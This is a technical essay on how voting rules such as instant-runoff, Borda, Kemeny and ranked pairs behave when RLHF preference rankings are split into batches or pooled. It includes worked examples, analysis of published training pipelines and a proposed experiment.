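A wins three majorities in each batch, and no rival wins more than two. When the batches are pooled, A's heavy defeats by B and C outweigh its narrow wins over them, so A keeps only two majorities, while B has three and comes first. Every pair has the same number of votes here, which would prevent the reversal under the ordinary loss but does not prevent it with majority labels. The example needs cyclic majorities, because if A beat every rival in both batches, it would also beat them all in the pool.

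### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Another way to change the voting rule is to change the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses meant to reproduce two classical rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. If Δ is the preferred response's lead in score, the Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is σ(−Δ/τ), where τ is a small constant. This is close to zero when the preferred response scores higher and close to one when it scores lower, so the total approximates the number of contradictions. The Soft Copeland loss has a similar S-shaped curve, plus a small penalty on large score gaps.

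An and colleagues compare losses on four properties, but not on reinforcement: electing majority options, respecting unanimity, electing Condorcet winners, and ignoring irrelevant alternatives. Both new losses still sum over comparisons, so a reward function that minimizes the loss on each of two batches also minimizes it on the pool. As with Bradley-Terry, this result does not cover batches that agree only on the top response.

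The Soft Copeland loss also probably does not reproduce Copeland's rule. An and colleagues prove that it gets the direction of a pair right when fitted to that pair alone. But as τ approaches zero, the loss adds nearly the same penalty for every comparison that the scores get wrong, and minimizing the total penalty is Kemeny's rule. To find out whether reinforcement holds, a developer would have to analyse the loss itself rather than rely on known results about Copeland's rule.

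### Rewards built from a few features

The Borda result assumes that the model can give each response any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights.

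Ge and colleagues show that, under this restriction, a model fitted with Bradley-Terry or almost any other convex loss can score B above A even if every rater prefers A. It can also contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Both failures occur even with equal numbers of comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues found that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry model does respect unanimity. Ge and colleagues do not study reinforcement, but they note that no linear rule can reproduce the Borda count, so the proof for balanced data no longer applies.

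Reinforcement can also fail in ordinary reward-model training, as the following example shows. Four responses have two features each: A is (2, 3), B is (0, 3), C is (2, 2) and D is (1, 0). Raters compare every pair 100 times in each batch, and the table shows how many times the first response in each pair wins.

| Pair | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| A–C | 55 | 88 | 143 |
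| A–D | 65 | 99 | 164 |
| B–C | 54 | 87 | 141 |
| B–D | 64 | 99 | 163 |
| C–D | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| Fitted weights | 0.03, 0.20 | 0.02, 1.84 | −0.02, 0.58 |

A and B differ only in the first feature, so the sign of its weight decides which scores higher. The weight is positive in both batches, which puts A first, and negative in the pool, which puts B first. Yet in the pooled data A beats B directly and does better than B against both C and D, so an unrestricted model would keep A first.

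The reversal comes from a poor fit. With no weight on the first feature, the best pooled model predicts that B beats C 64% of the time, but raters preferred B in 70.5% of comparisons. C has the first feature and B lacks it, so a negative weight lowers C's score relative to B's and improves the fit. A also has the feature, so its score falls too. The gaps are only about 0.05 in the pool, so this example shows only that a reversal is possible with balanced data.

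Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether better comparison data could fix linear reward models. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's, and each voter as a direction in the same space. A voter prefers the response at the tip if the arrow points within 90 degrees of the voter's direction. Voters can be people or written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. They prove that if the arrows are equally long and cover all directions evenly, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ in direction. If the lengths vary, the model can violate a unanimous preference even when the directions are evenly spread. In either case, it can contradict majority rankings.

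Hollender and Kraiczy do not study reinforcement either, but for the Bradley-Terry loss a short calculation settles it in their ideal setting. The loss for a lead of *s* can be written as

ln(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) = *h*(*s*) − *s*/2,

where *h*(*s*) has the same value for *s* and −*s*. When the arrows cover all directions evenly, the total of the *h* terms depends only on the overall size of the weights, not on their direction. The *s*/2 terms are smallest in total loss when the weights point along the sum of the voters' directions, each counted with length one. The fitted weights therefore point that way. These sums add when batches merge, so if A outscores B along the sum for each batch, it also does so along the sum for the pool. Reinforcement holds.

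Real data are finite and fall well short of this ideal. In the four-response example, raters compare every pair equally often, but the arrows lie along only six lines, and the longest arrow is more than three times as long as the shortest.

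## Which training pipelines are exposed?

An ordinary reward model trained on two combined batches can reverse a winner that both batches share if the comparisons are uneven or the model has too few features. The IRV version of the paradox requires three more specific conditions. First, several people or AI judges must rank the same three or more responses to one prompt. Second, the developer must choose the training target with a rule that lacks reinforcement, such as IRV. Third, the developer must either count each batch separately or recount as new batches arrive. No published pipeline appears to meet all three conditions, though the 2023 OpenAssistant dataset comes close.

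### A false consensus and a flipped target

Suppose the two 13-ranking batches from the earlier example arrive in different weeks, and the developer keeps only each week's winner. Response A wins both weeks, so it looks like a well-supported target. Without the rankings, the developer cannot later discover that the pooled count elects B.

If a developer keeps the rankings and recounts them every week, a new batch that elects A can move A from first place to last. For example, the IRV order after the first week is A, B, C. The second week's rankings also elect A on their own, but combining them with the first week's changes the order to B, C, A. If the developer splits each order into pairs for training, two of the three labels reverse, from "A over B" to "B over A" and from "A over C" to "C over A".

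A single count of all the rankings cannot cause either failure, since there is no second result for it to contradict.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run RLHF in a single pass and developers keep updating their preference data and reward models. But a new round of collection usually covers new responses, and the paradox can occur only when raters rank the old ones again. A developer might collect such repeat rankings to check one vendor's rankings against another's, or to settle prompts on which the first raters disagreed.

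### OpenAssistant and ranked pairs

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, built with help from more than 13,500 volunteers. One of the volunteers' tasks was to drag two or more replies to the same message into order of preference. Several volunteers ranked each set independently, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method.

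Ranked pairs counts how many people prefer each option in every pair. It then goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and locks each one in, unless doing so would complete a cycle with those already locked. The top option is the one that no locked preference places below another. Removing that option and repeating this last step gives the rest of the order.

In the earlier example of 23 people with cyclic majorities, C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. The rule locks in C over A and then B over C. It skips A over B, which would close the cycle, so the final order is B, C, A. IRV elected A from the same rankings.

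OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings using ranked pairs, a voting rule that, like IRV, can violate reinforcement. The reward model trained on the merged order, split into pairs, so the voting rule determined the training targets. But Kilcher and colleagues describe merging the rankings only after all the volunteers for a set had finished, so the third condition was not met.

The panels were also too small. The published settings called for three rankings per set and allowed at most two replies per message, although the settings changed during collection. With two replies, ranked pairs is the same as majority rule.

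Even with more replies, three complete rankings cannot produce the paradox. They can only be split into a batch of one and a batch of two. If reply A wins both, the lone volunteer ranks A first. In the other batch, for each rival, at least one of the two volunteers prefers A, because ranked pairs never elects a reply that both volunteers rank below the same rival. A therefore beats every rival by at least two to one across the three rankings, and ranked pairs always elects a reply that does so.

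### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups whose members disagree. Groups of about five people wrote their opinions on UK policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted candidate group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

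The system holds two votes (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*). In the first, it samples 16 drafts, ranks them by each member's predicted preferences, and keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has four winners, which the members then rank themselves. Both votes use the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of head-to-head victories, and each chain's strength is that of its narrowest victory.

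Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical drafts would not split the vote. IRV also has this property, so a developer with the same concern could reasonably choose it. Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze rule because it lets a slight majority override a minority. If one draft insults a minority and the other 99 are neutral and interchangeable, a slight majority is enough to elect the insulting one.

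The winning statements do not seem to have become training targets. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that summarises the paper's supplement, the developers trained the drafting model on statements with an average quality rating above five out of seven. They trained the predicting model on individual participants' rankings, split into pairs, with a Bradley-Terry loss. Each group also ranked statements written for that group, so a second group's rankings could not be added to the first's.

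### Pipelines that hold no vote

InstructGPT's developers split each rater's ranking into pairs and did not use a voting rule to choose a winner, so the IRV paradox could not arise however the rankings were batched. They also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there were usually no rankings from different raters to combine. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) quotes their explanation that they did this because of cost. They added that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed.

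Splitting rankings into pairs also discards information that IRV needs. In the 26-ranking example, the pooled count has eight ABC, nine BAC and nine CAB rankings, and B wins. Replacing one BAC and one CAB with one ABC and one CBA leaves every head-to-head result unchanged. In both cases A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 17 to 9. But after the replacement A and C have nine first places each and B has eight, so B is eliminated and A wins. Someone who has only the pairs cannot tell the two cases apart, so a developer who wanted an IRV target would have to run the count before splitting the rankings.

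*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) changes whose preferences count but still involves no vote. Its method, DemPO, uses sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The raters come from PRISM, a dataset with 57,750 usable pairs from 1,394 raters. One version draws a panel of 145 raters that resembles US adults on seven attributes, such as age and education, and trains only on the panel's 5,737 pairs. The other keeps every rater but weights each one by the chance of being drawn. Both train with DPO on comparisons that individual raters made within their own conversations, so there is no shared set of rankings to merge.

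DemPO uses several voting rules, but only to compare finished models. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, produced 15,000 rankings of answers from five models, and Sana and colleagues combined these rankings with six methods, including Borda, Copeland and Kemeny but not IRV. The model trained on the drawn panel came first. In the largest version, the judge ranked its answers above those of the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time.

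Sana and colleagues also prove that the loss for a drawn panel, averaged over the lottery, equals the loss in the weighted version. This holds because losses add up across raters. IRV winners cannot be added up this way, so combining the winners from separate panels need not give the winner for the full pool.

Batches can also consist of different prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compares post-training to an election with many districts. In its example, a pretrained model cannot tell prompts apart, so it must handle them all the same way. Standard RLHF then selects the approach with the highest Borda score summed over all prompts. Because the scores add, an approach that wins on each of two sets of prompts also wins on both together. That approach may still be a poor choice for particular prompts, which is the problem the paper addresses.

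### Panels of AI judges

AI judges make it cheap to collect several rankings of the same responses. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to follow written principles such as "favour concise answers". For the training data, four AI models scored and ranked the responses to each prompt, and an algorithm merged their rankings into one target. This produced about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

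The algorithm searches each judge's ranking for the longest list of responses whose order enough judges support, for example three of the four. The list can skip responses. The longest list found goes at the top of the merged order, and the remaining responses follow in the order given by the judge whose ranking produced that list. Yu and colleagues say that enough judges must support every pair on the list, but their pseudocode checks only neighbouring pairs. If three of the four judges support A over B and three support B over C, as few as two may support A over C.

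Yu and colleagues do not examine whether this rule satisfies reinforcement. They ran it once per prompt on a fixed panel of four, so no reversal could appear. One could appear if a developer later had newer models rank the same responses and counted the old and new rankings together. Pipelines seem most likely to become exposed this way, because old responses are easy to store and new AI rankings cost little.

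Devine's own method, Repeat Ranking, has one AI judge rank the same responses several times. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, with the responses in a different random order each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings. Devine then used the Borda count, which satisfies reinforcement, to select the best and worst responses as a training pair.

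Devine also filtered the prompts by how well the five rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Training on the most consistent half matched or beat training on all the prompts in five of six languages. Merging batches can affect a filter like this even when it cannot change a shared winner. If one batch ranks three responses ABC every time and an equally large batch ranks them ACB every time, *W* is 1 in each batch but 0.75 in the pool. The prompt could pass the filter in each batch but fail it in the pool, although A came first in every ranking.

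### IRV at the answering stage

Researchers have used IRV to choose a model's answers. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, instead asked the model to end each attempt with a ranking of possible answers. They collected eight rankings per question and combined them by IRV, by the Borda count, or by a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. For open-weight models, they used the model's probabilities to break ties.

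The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of questions covering common sense, science, mathematics and other topics.

| Model | Most common answer | IRV | Borda | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

Rankings raised accuracy by two to five points, while the choice among the three rules changed it by about one point at most. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

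The paradox could occur here too. A user might collect eight more rankings that elect the same answer as the first eight, yet get a different answer when counting all 16 together. Wang, Wang and Huang use the winning answer only as the model's reply, not for training, but a developer could easily fine-tune the model on the answers that IRV selected.

No published system appears to choose its training targets by IRV. The losses that An and colleagues designed imitate Copeland's and Kemeny's rules. The jury scheme proposed, but not implemented, by Conitzer and colleagues would meet the first condition and, under some rules, the second. Published work is only a rough guide to commercial practice because good feedback data often stays proprietary, as Kilcher and colleagues point out.

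### How many raters see the same prompt?

Pipelines usually collect one ranking per prompt. Besides InstructGPT, Devine describes two well-known datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, in which a person picks the better of two responses. In a third, Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt once. The table lists the pipelines discussed here, along with HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Pipeline | Judgements of the same responses | Responses judged together | How the judgements are merged |
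|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Usually 1 | 4 to 9 | No vote |
| DemPO | 1 | Several | No vote |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | 2 | Average of the three closest ratings |
| OpenAssistant | 3 | 2 in the published settings | Ranked pairs |
| RewardAnything | 4, from AI judges | Several | Longest order with enough support |
| Repeat Ranking | 5, from one AI judge | 7 | Borda count |
| Habermas Machine | About 5 | 4 | Schulze rule, not used for training |

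Without a tie-break, a three-option IRV paradox requires at least 13 panel members, and none of these panels is that large. If one of these developers switched to IRV, any reversal among three responses would therefore depend on how the count broke a tie.

Larger panels are more likely when the public helps choose a model's principles. Sana and colleagues tested their models against a 75-clause constitution from an earlier project. About 1,000 US adults had proposed 1,127 statements for it and cast 38,252 votes. They voted on each statement separately rather than ranking them, but a similar project could ask participants to rank a few competing principles.

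### Who decides what goes into a batch?

Developers set the delivery schedule, and vendors usually decide which raters work on each delivery. On an open platform like OpenAssistant, volunteers join and leave at will, and the software assigns tasks. Individual raters rarely control the batches, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can influence the result through their labels and the comparisons they choose to supply.

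In federated training, the developer doesn't choose whether to split the raters into batches. Each organisation keeps its raters' data on its own servers and shares only summaries, so its raters form a batch. If every organisation sent only its IRV winner, the third condition would hold by design and nobody could check the pooled count. In the simplest form of federated training, each organisation instead sends the gradient of its loss, which is used to adjust the model. Adding the gradients gives the gradient of the pooled loss, so the result matches ordinary training on all the comparisons.

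Someone who sees the rankings before dividing them could exploit IRV. Suppose a vendor holds all 26 rankings from the example and wants a developer to train towards A. If the vendor delivers the rankings as the two batches of 13, a developer who accepts any response that wins both batches will train towards A. The vendor could not do the same for C because C does not meet the conditions for winning both parts of a split.

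Control over when to stop collecting rankings can work in a similar way. In McCune and Wilson's example with 530 rankings, a manager who preferred B could declare the data complete after two batches, before the other two batches made A the winner.

A vendor with this much control would often have simpler options, such as choosing sympathetic raters or changing their instructions. But manipulating the batches has the advantage of keeping every ranking genuine, so a developer who audited the work by asking raters to confirm their rankings would find nothing wrong.

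## How much would the paradox change a trained model?

Even if a developer chose training targets by IRV, the paradox would probably change few of them. At the rate simulated for two large batches, it would change the target for about 20 prompts in 100,000. That is too few to affect a model noticeably, unless most of the changes go in the same direction on the same topic. The paradox is more common with small panels, but two small panels are far more likely to choose different winners than to produce the paradox.

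### One flipped target

In the 26-ranking example, response A wins both batches but B wins the pooled count, so a developer would train on "A over B" if they used the batch results and "B over A" if they used the pooled count.

In the DPO loss, as Tang and Feng write it, a response's score is the log of how much more probable training has made it, multiplied by a constant. Let *d* be A's score minus B's. The loss is −ln σ(*d*) if the label favours A and −ln σ(−*d*) if it favours B. A label favouring A pushes *d* up with strength σ(−*d*), and one favouring B pushes it down with strength σ(*d*). The two strengths sum to one, so flipping the label changes the push on *d* by exactly one, whatever the model has already learned. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the average push changes by 1/100,000.

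At the start of training *d* is zero, so the push is 1/2 towards either A or B. If the developer instead trained on all 26 raters' comparisons of A and B, 17 would push towards A and nine towards B, for an average push of 0.15 towards A. Either single label therefore overstates how much the raters agree.

Tang and Feng also give a loss that compares the best response with all the others at once. With three responses and a target of A, training initially pushes A's score up by 2/3 and the other two down by 1/3 each. Changing the target to B swaps the effects on A and B and leaves the effect on C unchanged. The change can be bigger if a developer trains on complete orders. Batch 2 gives the order A, C, B and the pooled count gives B, C, A, so all three pairwise labels reverse.

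### Twenty prompts or 25,000?

Suppose a developer has one training pair for each of 100,000 prompts. Each pair contrasts a long response with a short one, and the long one is the target in 75% of pairs. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature gives the long response a lead of ln 3, or 1.099. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the long response is the target in only 75% − ε/2 of pairs, and its lead shrinks.

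| Source of the rate | Rate | Flipped prompts | Lead of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large batches, simulated | 0.02% | 20 | 1.098 |
| Two batches of five, simulated | 0.37% | 370 | 1.089 |
| Real elections, best grouping of whole precincts | 3.0% | 3,000 | 1.020 |
| Real elections, best split of individual ballots | 24.8% | 24,800 | 0.515 |

Twenty flips is a small change even compared with ordinary sampling variation. If the developer collected another 100,000 labels from the same population, the number favouring the long response would typically differ from its expected value by about 137.

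The last row is not a forecast, because McCune and Wilson choose each split after seeing the ballots. To flip 24,800 targets, someone would have to see the rankings first and then divide the raters separately for each prompt. The precinct figure also assumes someone searches for the best grouping each time.

The first row may instead understate the rate for small panels, because it comes from simulated electorates of 1,000 or more. Plassmann and Tideman's rate for ten voters is about 18 times as high, though every reversal at that size depends on a tie-break. They also fitted their model to voters' rankings of candidates, not raters' rankings of model responses. If raters are more evenly divided than those voters were, the true rate could be higher at any panel size.

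### When flips add up

Random flips weaken what the model learns but do not reverse it. In the length example, the long response keeps its lead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Flips that follow a pattern can reverse what the model learns about a topic. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 prompts ask about a divisive topic, and the batch winner is a compromise response in 60 of them. If all 20 flips fall on those 60 and replace the compromise with a one-sided response, the compromise is the target in only 40. A model that treats the topic separately would learn to prefer one-sided answers there, even though only 0.02% of all targets changed.

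Whether flips line up like this depends partly on which of the pooled count's losers wins the batches. If the pooled runner-up wins them, the pooled winner has beaten it head to head in the final round, so moving to the pooled count gives a target that more raters prefer. If the batch winner is the option that the pooled count eliminates first, the pooled count may have discarded a widely acceptable compromise, as it does in the 26-ranking example.

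The 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives is a real case of the second kind. Mary Peltola won, Sarah Palin was the runner-up and Nick Begich was eliminated first. Yet Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head by 87,888 to 79,458 and Palin by 101,229 to 63,621. McCune and Wilson found hundreds of ways to divide Alaska's 40 state House districts and its overseas ballots into two groups so that Begich wins both, but none where Palin wins both.

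This kind of reversal was the exception. In eight of the nine elections where grouping whole precincts produced the paradox, the overall runner-up won both groups. If response data were similar, most reversals would favour the pooled count, and the effects of the two kinds would partly cancel out in training.

Response data may differ, because the choice of responses affects which conflicts can appear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses: one balanced, two reflecting opposite values, such as religious and secular, and one default answer from a Llama model. In every country, average preferences centred on "balanced", but many people clearly leaned to one side. A balanced response that is many people's second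 choice could easily be eliminated first under IRV.

Ordinary datasets rarely offer such a choice. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models for sets of four responses to the same everyday prompts. On average, 15% of the sets included a response reflecting traditional values. When they instead asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Collecting more varied responses makes it easier to learn what different people want, but may also create more contests between a compromise and two extremes.

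### Experiments with different labels and raters

Three training experiments give some idea of how much changing the labels affects a trained model, though none flips a known share of labels.

The most recent experiment, by Sana and colleagues, changed which raters supplied the labels. The advantage of training on their representative panel instead of on everyone grew with model size, from one to eight billion parameters. Differences between groups of raters can therefore affect a trained model even when every label is a genuine preference. But each rater held their own conversations, so the prompts and responses changed along with the labels, and the experiment does not isolate the labels' effect.

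Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts the same but changed how much the responses varied. An AI judge picked the response in each pair that better reflected a chosen value, such as tradition, and they trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on these labels, using DPO and two other methods. The trained models beat the originals on that value only about half the time when responses were sampled in the usual way, but about 70–90% of the time when the responses were deliberately varied. Consistent labels had little effect when the responses hardly differed, so a flip should matter most when A and B differ clearly in something the model can learn.

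The judge agreed with hand-made labels on 78% to 86% of a test set, depending on the value, so many training labels were probably wrong by human standards. The models still learned, but the same judge also scored the results, so the experiment does not show how well training tolerates the judge's mistakes.

In 2024, Devine removed unreliable labels instead of changing them. Averaged over six languages, models trained on the 25%, 50% and 75% of prompts whose responses GPT-4 ranked most consistently all beat a model trained on every prompt. Devine suggests that rankings are inconsistent when responses are hard to tell apart, such as "Paris" and "The capital city of France is Paris". If reversals between random batches mostly occur on such prompts, most of them swap two responses of similar quality and do little harm. This reasoning does not apply to reversals caused by a real difference between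 two groups.

### Batches that simply disagree

Reinforcement applies only when two batches have the same winner. Small batches often have different winners, even when they come from the same population and there are only two responses. The table gives the chance that two randomly drawn panels choose different winners by majority vote.

| Share of the population preferring A | Two panels of 5 | Two panels of 13 |
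|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 35% |
| 70% | 27% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.4% |

With an 80–20 preference between two responses on every prompt, two panels of five would disagree on about 11,000 of 100,000 prompts, some 30 times the 370 reversals simulated for two batches of five. Switching to a rule that satisfies reinforcement would not reduce these disagreements, because with two responses the count would still be a majority vote.

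GPT-4's rankings suggest that close calls are common, at least for AI judges. In Devine's data, only 8.4% of top responses came first in all five rankings, as mentioned earlier, and only 20.2% of bottom responses came last in all five. If every prompt had a favourite with the same chance of coming first each time, that chance would be about 61%, since 0.61⁵ is about 0.084. This is a rough estimate because prompts surely vary. Human raters are also inconsistent, and they differ in taste as well.

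The damage depends on what the developer does with the conflicting results. If the developer trains on both batches' labels, "A over B" and "B over A" cancel exactly while the two scores are equal, and the model learns no preference from the pair. If the developer keeps only the first batch, the target depends on which panel came first.

### The missing experiment

To measure the paradox directly, a researcher needs many people to rank the same three or more responses. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, comes close. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. But each person chose only the best of four responses, so the data do not show which response would receive that person's vote if their first choice were eliminated.

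A researcher could still use the first choices to count how many prompts are at risk, because the paradox cannot occur on a prompt where more than half of the people rank the same response first. The same data would show how often two halves of a panel favour different responses.

The survey had far larger panels. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, so each prompt received about 5,000 choices, or roughly 1,000 per country if the samples were equal. Participants in all five countries saw translations of the same prompts and responses. If they had ranked the four responses instead of choosing one, a researcher could have run IRV in each country and on the pooled rankings.

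Training a model would take more prompts. One design would have 26 people rank the responses to each of Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts, giving two batches of 13 per prompt and 67,132 rankings in total. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates, if each ranking took three minutes, the raters would cost roughly $94,000 to $302,000.

Before seeing any rankings, the researcher would split the raters into batches in two ways, at random and by a characteristic such as age or country. They would then run IRV on each batch and on the full pool, using a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. For each prompt, they would record whether the batches had different winners, the same winner as the pool, or the same winner as each other but not the pool (a reversal). They would separately count reversals that depend on a tie-break. For every reversal, they would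 compare the two winners head-to-head to see which one more raters preferred.

If none of the 2,582 prompts showed a reversal, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for that division was below about 0.12%. That would rule out a rate as high as the 0.37% simulated for ten voters, but it could not confirm one as low as 0.02%. For random batches, the researcher can estimate the rate more precisely by splitting the same rankings thousands of times. Dividing by age or country gives only one split, so the researcher would need more prompts to be more precise.

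The last step is to train two models on the prompts where the batches agree, one on the batch winners and one on the pooled winners. Their targets would differ only where a reversal occurred. With so few differences, chance variation between training runs could hide the effect, so each model should be trained several times, and the reversed prompts may need extra weight. A third model, trained with the same number of targets flipped at random, would show whether reversals do more damage than ordinary label noise. New raters from each group would then compare the models' answers to new prompts, with results reported by group because an overall average could hide a loss for one group.

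## How can batch and pooled results be made to agree, and at what cost?

A developer can make batch and pooled results agree by changing either the counting procedure or the voting rule. The simpler change is to run a single IRV count of all the rankings, so that there are no separate batch results. Changing the voting rule helps even when nobody can pool the rankings. But deterministic rules that preserve a winner shared by every batch are generally open to distortion by near-duplicate responses, which IRV resists.

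### Pooling without moving the rankings

The simplest procedure is to keep every ranking and recount them all when a new batch arrives. If the organisations holding the batches cannot share individual rankings, they can send totals instead, such as the number of raters who gave each possible ranking. That takes six numbers for three responses and 24 for four, but 362,880 for nine, nearly all of them zero.

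A shorter list is enough for long rankings. Each round of IRV uses only the first-place counts among the options still in the race, and an organisation can work these out in advance for every set of options that might remain. A set of *k* options needs *k* counts. Each of the *m* options belongs to 2^(*m* − 1) sets, so the full list has

*m* · 2^(*m* − 1)

numbers: 12 for three options, 32 for four and 2,304 for nine. From five options upwards, this is shorter than one count per ranking. For the two batches of 13 in the earlier example, the useful part of the list is as follows, with the counts in alphabetical order:

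| Options remaining | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 9, 9 |
| A, B | 7, 6 | 10, 3 | 17, 9 |
| A, C | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |
| B, C | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |

In the combined lists, A has the fewest first places and is eliminated. The row for B and C then shows that B wins by 17 to 9. This is the correct pooled result, although A won both batches.

If every organisation can take part throughout the count, each needs to send even less. Each reports first-place counts for all nine responses, learns which one is eliminated, reports new counts for the other eight, and so on, sending 44 numbers over eight rounds. An organisation that has deleted its rankings cannot do this, so a developer who expects more batches should ask for the full list at the start.

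Totals do not guarantee privacy. With three options, the 12 set counts are enough to work out exactly how many raters gave each ranking, which may identify someone in a small batch.

### Elimination orders as a warning

A developer who does not want to pool every prompt can first compare the batches' elimination orders. If they match, the pooled order is the same, because an option with the fewest first-place rankings in every batch also has the fewest overall.

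Batches can have different elimination orders without a reversal occurring. An elimination order shows which option came last in each round but not by how much, and the pooled result depends on those margins. In the 26-ranking example, adding one ABC ranking to each batch prevented the reversal without changing either order.

If two batches produce different orders, the developer therefore has a reason to pool the rankings for that prompt. The check saves the most work when each prompt has three responses. With nine, two batches will rarely agree on the whole order, so the developer may as well pool everything.

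### Which rules keep a shared winner?

Young's 1975 theorem identifies the rules that satisfy reinforcement for winners. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, restate it with three conditions:

- Anonymity: every rater counts equally.
- Neutrality: the rule treats every option equally.
- Consistency: if two batches have any winners in common, the winners of the pooled count are exactly those common winners.

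A rule for choosing winners from complete rankings satisfies all three conditions if and only if it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. A fourth condition, continuity, requires that a large enough group can always outweigh a small one. Adding it excludes the tie-breaking rules.

The easy direction of the theorem is that under a points system, an option that wins every batch also wins when the batches are pooled, because points add across batches. The converse restricts developers more, because anyone who wants both this guarantee and equal treatment has to use points.

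The theorem allows any choice of points for each rank. Counting first places qualifies, even though in the earlier four-rule example it elected a response that 13 of 21 raters put last. A rule that gave a point only for last place would qualify too. Borda is a better choice because it uses the whole ranking and rewards higher places, but reinforcement alone is not a reason to prefer it to other points-based rules.

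Choosing a scoring rule also means giving up the guarantee of electing a Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule can always elect Condorcet winners and also be consistent, however it handles rankings without one. The following example uses the idea of their proof:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| BAC | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BCA | 5 | 0 | 5 |
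| CAB | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In batch 1 the majorities form a cycle: C beats A by 9 to 3, B beats C by 8 to 4, and A beats B by 7 to 5. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority and elects B. In batch 2, B beats A by 4 to 3 and everyone puts C last, so B wins again. But in the pool A beats both B and C by 10 to 9, so ranked pairs, like any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, must elect A.

IRV gives the same three results. Borda ties B and C at 13 points in batch 1, elects B in batch 2, and elects B in the pool with 24 points to A's 20. It rejects A, the Condorcet winner, but A wins each pairwise comparison by only one rater. This drawback is small here, but larger when a clear majority prefers the response that Borda rejects.

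### Which rules keep a shared ranking?

Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, avoids the conflict by requiring agreement on whole rankings instead of winners. Young and Levenglick prove that it is the only neutral rule for producing rankings that is consistent and satisfies Condorcet's principle. It is consistent because the number of contradictions in the pool is the sum of the numbers in the batches, so a ranking with the fewest in each batch also has the fewest in the pool.

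Under Kemeny's rule, batches that produce the same complete ranking also produce it when pooled, but batches that share only a winner may not elect that winner when pooled. In the 19-rater example, the rule ranks the candidates B, C, A in batch 1 and B, A, C in batch 2, but A, B, C in the pool. B wins both batches and loses the pool because the guarantee doesn't cover batches with different rankings. IRV already preserves shared rankings, except in some cases with ties. A developer who switches from IRV to Kemeny's rule will therefore reliably elect Condorcet winners, but still can't be sure that a winner shared by every batch will win the pool.

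Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute in general, and Boehmer and colleagues point out that even verifying a proposed Kemeny ranking is hard. This matters for a university ranking all its applicants, but it matters little for nine responses, because a computer can try all 362,880 orders. Instability is a more relevant problem for training data. Lederer cites an example in which a small change to the raters' rankings almost reverses the Kemeny ranking.

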